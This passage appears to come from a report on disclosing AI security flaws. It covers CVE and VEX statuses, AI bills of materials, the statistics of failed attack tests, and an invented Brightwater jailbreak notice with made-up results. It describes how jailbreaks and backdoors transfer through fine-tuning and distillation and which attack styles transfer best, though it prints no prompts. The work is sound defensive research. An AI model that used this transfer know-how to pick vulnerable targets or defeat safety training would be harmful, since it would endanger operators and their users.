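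Like NVIDIA, Bieringer and colleagues hold that weaknesses in AI systems are generally independent of the particular model. NVIDIA concludes that a number for each model would add nothing useful, while Bieringer and colleagues conclude that AI security needs its own reporting scheme. They argue that existing schemes depend on software that outsiders can inspect. AI companies often keep their models and data confidential, which makes it hard for anyone else to reproduce a reported flaw.

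Bieringer and colleagues compared nine existing databases and found that, as of June 2025, only three contained incidents that others could reproduce. The largest, the OECD's collection of more than 4,500 entries, was not among them. They propose an independent body to oversee AI security reporting and advise those affected.

A new body would not automatically overcome the secrecy they describe, since companies could refuse to give it details of their models and data. They also acknowledge that nobody has settled what information is needed to generalise from one reported incident to others. Until someone does, a third party could still be unable to judge its own exposure from an AI-specific form, even one with many more fields than a CVE record.

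Leaving weaknesses out of a register because every model has them is also risky. Lohn and Hoffman (2022), in *Securing AI*, cite a British government policy of not disclosing flaws in software that is "vulnerable-by-design", on the grounds that fixing one flaw in such software brings no security benefit. They warn that similar reasoning about AI could leave the users of many more systems unaware of the risks. Lohn and Hoffman want disclosures to inform users and their security teams as well as vendors, because vendors often can't fully repair a model.

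The CVE programme was still working out its position in 2025. January notes from the CVE Program (2025) describe "surprisingly mixed results" from a survey and continuing difficulty in defining AI-related vulnerabilities. By October, its AI working group had drafted a guide to when flaws in AI products should receive CVE numbers. According to the minutes of the CVE Board (2025), the group emphasised that most issues arise in applications rather than in models, which is close to NVIDIA's view. The discussion also covered the need for precise guidance on how vulnerabilities differ from weaknesses and exploits. *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025) classifies existing records and separates flaws in the AI supply chain from adversarial attacks on AI, a distinction that would help with such guidance.

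Numbering models would not by itself show who is exposed, and even ordinary software has this problem. Aubrey Olandt of the software company Red Hat described how hard it is to trace a flaw in a shared component to the products that contain it, at a July forum that the CVE Program (2026) held on flaws that AI tools find in software. Inconsistent names and incomplete identifiers cause false alarms and leave customers unsure whether they are affected. Makers of ordinary software can list the components they use, but an equivalent list for a model would have to include its lineage and training data, which many developers don't publish.

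Another speaker at the forum, Jerry Gamblin of the security company Empirical Security, described CVE as a solution to a naming problem. Jailbreaks have that problem too. "Inception", one of the two jailbreaks in CERT/CC's 2025 note, was named by the person who reported it, and another researcher could publish the same method under a different name. A common number would let a firm see that the two reports describe the same attack, but the firm would still need results for its own model and version.

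## What a write-up needs to say so that others can judge their exposure

An operator who reads about an attack on someone else's model has to estimate how likely it is to work on their own. Bieringer and colleagues suggest collecting far more detail than a CVE record holds, including the model's architecture, training procedure, guardrails and the origin of its components. They don't say which of these details matter most. Experiments on transfer help identify them, because a detail is worth asking for only if it changes the operator's estimate. The recommendations below are this report's synthesis of that evidence.

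### The model and its origins

Every write-up should give the model's full name and version, the date of the test and the access route, such as a website, a programming interface or downloaded weights. A family name is too vague, as the gap between two generations of Gemini Pro showed. The date matters because an operator can change a hosted model without telling anyone. Longpre and colleagues point out that users often can't tell which version of a hosted product they are using, and that nobody may be able to reproduce a problem after the operator has fixed it. For downloaded weights, the author can add a *hash*, a short string computed from a file, which changes if the file changes. The author should also mention any compression, since some attacks work only on compressed copies.

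The write-up should next describe the model's lineage, including its parent, any known descendants, and how each was derived. Tan's and Cui's groups found that jailbreaks and backdoors can both carry over to fine-tuned descendants. The lineage should also include any model whose answers were used as training data, because distillation increased transfer in experiments by Angell and colleagues.

The author should name each known source of training data, with the date of the copy and any filtering, since copies of one collection can differ. If the author suspects poisoning, the most useful thing to publish is a way to recognise the tampered documents, so that other developers can count how many they trained on. Experiments by Souly and colleagues suggest that this count matters more than the percentage of the training data that was tampered with.

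The write-up also has to describe the test setup, including the tokeniser, system prompt, safety filters and tools. In Reflection's tests, a short added instruction nearly stopped an attack on one model, so readers need to know what instructions a model had to interpret an attack's success rate. Bieringer and colleagues want reports to describe a system's guardrails and what happens when they activate.

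A write-up should describe what access the attacker had, because an attack threatens only systems that give attackers the same access. A prompt injection hidden in an email can't reach a chatbot that never reads email. The consequences also depend on the application. For example, an attack that makes a vision system confuse red and green matters far more in a self-driving car than at a supermarket checkout that identifies apples.

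### The attack and the tests

The author should give the class of attack and say whether it was tuned to one model, because both affect how well it transfers. Persona-style jailbreaks transfer far more often than ciphers, and soft prompts tuned to one model mostly fail on others. The author should also say whether the wording stayed the same across models, since success with reworded prompts doesn't demonstrate transfer.

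A success rate on the source model is hard to interpret unless readers know how robust that model is in general. In the 2026 Gray Swan replays, attacks that beat the most robust model often worked on the others, but attacks found on a much weaker model never worked on the most robust one. A write-up should therefore include the source model's result on a standard set of similar attacks and, for a jailbreak, its result on the harmful request without the jailbreak.

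A write-up needs to list every other model the team tested, including those on which the attack failed. Success on two other models is alarming if the team tried only two, and much less so if it tried 40. For each model, readers also need the number of attempts, the settings and the method of judging answers, since all three affect the measured success rate.

A suspected cause helps readers work out which other models could have the flaw, but it is often only a guess. Bieringer and colleagues warn that it may be impossible to prove whether a flaw came from the data, from reused weights or from code. The write-up should therefore state how confident the author is in the suspected cause, and on what evidence. If replacing one filter removes the problem and nothing else has changed, that is good evidence that the filter was the cause. The fact that two affected models come from the same developer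 is weak evidence for any particular cause, because such models usually have a lot in common.

The last item is any tested fix. CSET found that patches for machine-learning flaws often fix only part of the problem and can be expensive or harm performance, so it advises authors to emphasise other ways of reducing the risk. A useful entry gives the success rate, before and after the fix, of attacks that the developer didn't use to build it, and the fix's effect on ordinary requests.

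### What a failed test rules out

Suppose a team tries an attack on another model 20 times and it never works. If the true success rate is *p* and the tries are independent, the chance of 20 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)²⁰. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14.

The result is therefore compatible with a true success rate as high as about 14%. At that rate, an attacker would have a better than even chance of succeeding within five tries. After 300 straight failures, the upper limit falls to about 1%. For large tests with no successes, dividing 3 by the number of tries gives almost the same limit, so ruling out a rate of one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 tries without a success.

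If a team sends 30 prompts ten times each, the 300 answers may not be independent tries, because the ten answers to one prompt are likely to resemble one another. The cautious approach is to count 30 tries, one per prompt. The team can then say only that at most about 9.5% of such prompts would work at least once in ten attempts.

A write-up also needs to report how often the attack works on its source model. If it works only 5% of the time there, an equally vulnerable target has a 36% chance of producing 20 failures in a row. Judging errors also raise the upper limit on the attack's possible success rate against the target. If the judge misses one harmful answer in five, 300 recorded failures rule out only success rates above about 1.2%. This limit applies only to the attack as tested, not to one with a rewritten prompt.

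### Version lists, VEX statuses and component lists

Advisories for ordinary software usually list the affected versions, as the CVE record for GitLab does. For a flaw that a model learned in training, such a list can miss models derived from it that have different names. For example, a list of affected DeepSeek versions wouldn't include a customer's renamed, fine-tuned copy of V4 Flash.

A product with a flawed component isn't always vulnerable. The *VEX one page summary*, from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), gives the example of a product that never loads the affected code. VEX, the Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange, is a machine-readable way to state whether a particular flaw affects a particular product, so that customers don't waste time on flaws that can't harm them. *Minimum Requirements for Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)*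 (2023), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, requires every VEX statement to have one of four statuses.

| Status | What it requires or means | Difficulty with a learned flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Affected | The author must include an action statement, which should describe how to repair or reduce the problem | A model that fails 1% of the time gets the same status as one that fails 80% of the time |
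| Not affected | The author must give one of five set reasons or a written explanation | The set reasons assume that someone can locate the faulty code or block the attack completely |
| Fixed | The listed products contain a fix | Retraining may reduce the success rate without removing the flaw |
| Under investigation | The author has not reached a final status | Outsiders may never be able to settle the matter for a closed model |

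The five standard reasons for "not affected" are that the component is missing, the faulty code is missing, the code never runs, an attacker can't control it, or built-in protections prevent the attack. The last reason applies only if the protections stop every known form of the attack and users can't disable them. Reflection's added instruction wouldn't qualify because the attack still occasionally worked.

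VEX can carry better information than a status alone. An author can write their own explanation, add notes on how they reached the status, and create an identifier for a flaw that has no CVE number. Third parties can also write statements. But a program that reads only the status would miss a success rate recorded in the notes.

Two features of VEX are worth copying. It has no default status, so a product's absence from a document doesn't show whether the product is affected. Suppliers can also publish a statement that a flaw doesn't affect their products, as CISA's *When to Issue VEX Information* (2023) explains, and AI developers could report failed attacks in the same way. However, the description of FLARE-AI's VEX output mentions only the indicators "exploited", "investigating" and "remediated", none of which describes a model that resisted an attack.

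*SBOMs into Agentic AIBOMs* (2026) describes a version of VEX for AI systems that adds the statuses "Affected: Mitigated" and "Affected: Requires Review". The process starts with CVE numbers matched to components, then checks whether the faulty code runs and whether settings or isolation limit the damage. A jailbreak with no CVE number would apparently never enter this process.

A *software bill of materials*, or SBOM, lists what a product contains. CISA argued in 2023 that such lists should cover AI models and their data, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026). The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) has since published voluntary minimum elements for SBOMs for AI. These include a model's version, hash, tokeniser and training methods, the models it was fine-tuned or distilled from, the origin of its data, its filters, and a link to known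 vulnerabilities.

A list like this would supply much of the information about origins, but it includes a version and a date only for models, not for data sets. A data set's hash can partly make up for this. But if the data set is only a list of web addresses, the hash stays the same when the pages at those addresses change.

If two firms' model weights have the same hash, the firms are running the same file. But their models may be closely related when the hashes differ, because even slight fine-tuning or compression changes the hash. A program that looked only for matching hashes would miss every fine-tuned descendant. The Working Group's format can also record that one component largely derives from another, and the program should follow that entry.

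*Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) proposes using AI component lists to describe what a system is and how it ran, together with VEX to describe how a vulnerability affects it. The G7 group also considers a component list insufficient unless it connects to security advisories and vulnerability management tools. For a learned flaw, even a complete list usually identifies only which systems to test.

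### Grading the exposure of other systems

An *exposure statement* is the part of a write-up that identifies which other systems are likely affected, how likely that is, and the evidence for it. The four grades below are also this reference's synthesis, not an existing standard.

| Grade | When to use it | Reason to give |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | The unchanged attack worked on this version, and a control showed that the attack made the difference | Successes, attempts, date and settings |
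| Likely | Nobody has adequately tested the system, but evidence links the flaw to something it shares with an affected one, or the attack has beaten several more robust models | The shared item or the robustness results, and the strength of the evidence |
| Unknown | There is no adequate test and no specific link, or the evidence conflicts | What is missing |
| Unlikely | A test was large enough to rule out a stated success rate, or the system lacks a part that the attack needs | The rate ruled out, or the missing part |

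Any system the author doesn't mention counts as "unknown". So does a model that shares only an architecture with the affected one, unless the flaw is in the code that defines the network. The scale has no "safe" grade, because a test in which the attack fails covers only one attack on one configuration. CISA's *VEX Status Justification* (2022) makes a similar point about ordinary software, where a status applies to specific known vulnerabilities and new ones may emerge.

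A grade shows how sure the author is that the attack works on a system at all. An attack that works once in 100 tries can still be graded "confirmed", so the write-up needs to give the success rate beside the grade.

### A vague notice, rewritten

Here is an invented notice of the kind that a developer might publish:

> Researchers have discovered a jailbreak that affects Brightwater Chat and other leading AI models. We take security seriously and have released an update. Users of other models should contact their providers.

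A reader can't tell which versions failed, how often, or what "other leading models" have in common. The rewritten version below uses invented models, data and results.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Brightwater Chat 2.1, downloaded and tested on 2 June 2026 without compression; file hash attached |
| Lineage | Fine-tuned from Brightwater Base 2, as was Chat 2.0; public descendants listed in an appendix |
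| Data | Safety training used OpenRefusals, a public set of example refusals, in its January 2026 release without filtering; pre-training data not disclosed |
| Surroundings | Brightwater's own tokeniser and default system prompt; no safety filter or tools |
| Attack | A persona-style jailbreak in plain English, written by hand for Chat 2.1; same wording on every model |
| Result on the source | Harmful answers to 186 of 300 requests (62%), with one attempt each, and to 3 of 300 without the jailbreak |
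| General robustness | On a public set of other jailbreaks, harmful answers from Chat 2.1 20% of the time, Alder 1 15% and Tarn 4 2% |
| Other models tried | Chat 2.0: 171 of 300. Alder 1, from another developer that used OpenRefusals: 96 of 300. Tarn 4: 0 of 300. Moss 7: 0 of 20. At most 1% on any model without the jailbreak |
| Judging | Two people read every answer without knowing which model wrote it |
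| Suspected cause | Too few role-play examples in OpenRefusals. Moderate confidence: adding such examples helped, but any extra safety training might have done so |
| Fixes tested | Chat 2.2, trained with the added examples: 12 of 300 new requests (4%). A safety filter in front of Chat 2.1: 9 of 300 (3%), with 1% of ordinary requests blocked |
| Exposure | Confirmed: Chat 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2, and Alder 1. Likely: descendants of 2.0 and 2.1, and models trained on the same release of OpenRefusals. Unlikely: Tarn 4, with rates above 1% ruled out. Unknown: Moss 7 and all others |

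The first reader works for a firm that fine-tuned Chat 2.1 to book medical appointments. She might have assumed from the original notice that Brightwater's update had protected her system. The rewritten notice lists her model as likely affected, and the lineage entry explains that the update doesn't fix it because its weights are still derived from 2.1. She could repeat her fine-tuning on Chat 2.2, but that will take weeks, so she installs a filter first.

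She also tests her own model without the filter. It gives harmful answers to 210 of 300 requests with the jailbreak and to 45 of the same 300 without it. The original Chat 2.1 gave 3 harmful answers without the jailbreak, so the firm's fine-tuning seems to have weakened the safeguards. That is a separate flaw, and moving to Chat 2.2 might not fix it.

The second reader's company trained its own model on OpenRefusals, using a different architecture. He would probably have ignored the original notice because he uses nothing from Brightwater. The new one gives him a reason to check his records. They show that his company used the November 2025 release and added other safety training, so the link is weaker than for Alder 1. He tries 20 requests, sees no harmful answers and is tempted to stop.

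Because 20 failed attempts are still consistent with a success rate as high as 14%, he continues to 300 attempts and gets six harmful answers, compared with none for the bare requests. The jailbreak works on his model about 2% of the time, and a test of 20 requests would miss it two times out of three. His model's grade is now "confirmed", though the jailbreak works far less often on it than on Chat 2.1. Adding role-play examples is a reasonable first fix to try.

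The third reader runs a model from another developer with no known connection to Brightwater or OpenRefusals, so its grade is "unknown". The robustness figures help her decide how urgently to test. Her model gives harmful answers to 25% of the public jailbreaks, which makes it weaker than Chat 2.1 and Alder 1, and the Gray Swan results suggest that an attack that works on stronger models deserves prompt attention. If her model had scored 2%, as Tarn 4 did, she could reasonably have done other work first.

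A user who tests her supplier's model and finds no harmful answers in 300 tries records the grade "unlikely, rates above 1% ruled out", with the date and the model's version. When the supplier updates the model, she changes the grade back to "unknown" until she tests again.

### Objections to publishing this much

The most serious objection is that detailed notices help attackers. Even if a notice leaves out the prompts, attackers can use its list of affected models to choose targets. Bieringer and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to weigh the benefits of immediate sharing against the risk of alerting more attackers to vulnerable models. Longpre and colleagues warn that a central collection of unpatched flaws could itself attract attackers.

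But secrecy leaves operators uninformed when nobody can contact them directly. The developer of an open model usually has no list of the firms that fine-tuned it, so a public notice may be the only way to reach them. Most of the items in the Brightwater notice also help defenders more than attackers, because attackers can find out where a prompt works by trying it.

The prompts are a harder case. CSET advises authors to provide a working attack because defenders often can't tell whether a model has a flaw without one. It also judged that attacks on machine learning tended to be brittle and were more warnings than real threats. That judgement predates today's agents, which participants in the Gray Swan competitions repeatedly broke. Defenders still need working attacks, but there is now more reason to control who receives them.

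Developers may also object that lineage and training data are trade secrets, but some requests need only a narrow answer. If a notice contains fingerprints of poisoned documents, a developer can check its own data and publish how many survived filtering without revealing anything else about that data.

When the affected model is secret, Bieringer and colleagues suggest identifying the cause and demonstrating it on a second, public model, so that other developers could test for the same problem. This depends on finding the right cause, which they admit may be impossible. An alternative is to train a substitute that imitates the secret model's behaviour in the incident, but nobody yet knows how faithful such a copy would be or how much it would reveal about the original. The independent body they propose would verify that a substitute reproduces the flaw, while keeping the original's identity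 hidden.

Naming a competitor's model can expose the competitor to complaints from customers or regulators, and the author to claims that the accusation was unfair or that the test broke the terms of service. Bieringer and colleagues note that legal liability can remain unclear when nobody can establish a flaw's technical origin. An author can reduce the legal risk by publishing counts rather than a verdict. "Harmful answers to 96 of 300 requests on 2 June" is easier to defend than "Alder 1 is insecure". Showing the competitor the results in advance and printing its reply would also help.

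If the author doesn't name the competitor, its customers can't judge their exposure unless the competitor tells them. Longpre and colleagues call for legal protection for researchers who test in good faith, which would make such omissions less necessary.

Too many warnings would also be a problem, because operators will stop testing if authors grade every distant relative as likely affected. People can check grades later. If authors grade 100 models as "likely" and later tests confirm only eight, they are using the grade too freely and should require stronger links before using it. Disputed results need a referee. Longpre and colleagues describe a trial at the DEF CON 32 hacking conference in which participants had to submit statistically valid reports and an independent panel settled disagreements.

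Many reporters can't know a model's lineage or training data. They should be able to enter "unknown", because readers could take a blank for "none". The G7 group already tells authors to do this when a producer supplies no version, or when they can't obtain the file to compute its hash. People who tried early versions of FLARE-AI complained that some questions lacked an "unknown" option.

A long form can discourage people from reporting, so the first report might contain only what the reporter saw: the model, date, access route, attack and results. The developer could then add the model's lineage and training data, and a coordinator such as CERT/CC could arrange tests on other models. VEX rules would suit a report that is updated in this way, because they require a new version number whenever the content changes.

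### Staged disclosure and private test sets

With ordinary software, the person who finds a flaw usually gives the supplier an agreed period to repair it before publishing. Bieringer and colleagues point out that this doesn't work when no complete repair exists. They propose *disclosure datasets*, in which organisations collect harmful inputs and release them in batches. This spreads the work of preparing the data across everyone involved and gives providers time to restrict access or add other protections.

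Waiting for a batch would leave operators uninformed, so the facts about exposure should be published before the prompts. In the Brightwater case, the developers of the confirmed models and a coordinator would receive everything at once. A public notice with the versions, counts and grades could follow within days, and operators of likely affected models could apply to the coordinator for the test prompts. The prompts would be published later, on a date that doesn't depend on a perfect fix. FLARE-AI's design already allows different levels of access, giving developers full technical details and incident databases only public information.

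This schedule makes sense only while the attack is secret. Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 reporting systems, and only those of CERT/CC and Google asked whether the reporter had already made the flaw public or was about to. If a jailbreak is already circulating on social media, holding back the test prompts mainly delays the defenders.

Once developers have the prompts, they can train their models to refuse those exact prompts without removing the underlying weakness. To guard against this, the coordinator could write 600 requests that use the same jailbreak method in varied wording, give 300 to affected developers and keep the rest private. If a repaired model then fails on none of the first 300 but on 60 of the other 300, the developer has mostly taught it to recognise the shared prompts.

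Outsiders can't check whether the prompts in a private set are fair, so an independent reviewer should examine a sample. Running the test on a hosted model sends the prompts to the company that operates it, which could record them and use them for training. The coordinator can retire prompts after a few uses, or have the company run the model in an isolated environment that keeps no logs. A firm whose supplier refuses both can still ask for the number of attempts and successes on the current version, with the filters and instructions the firm uses.
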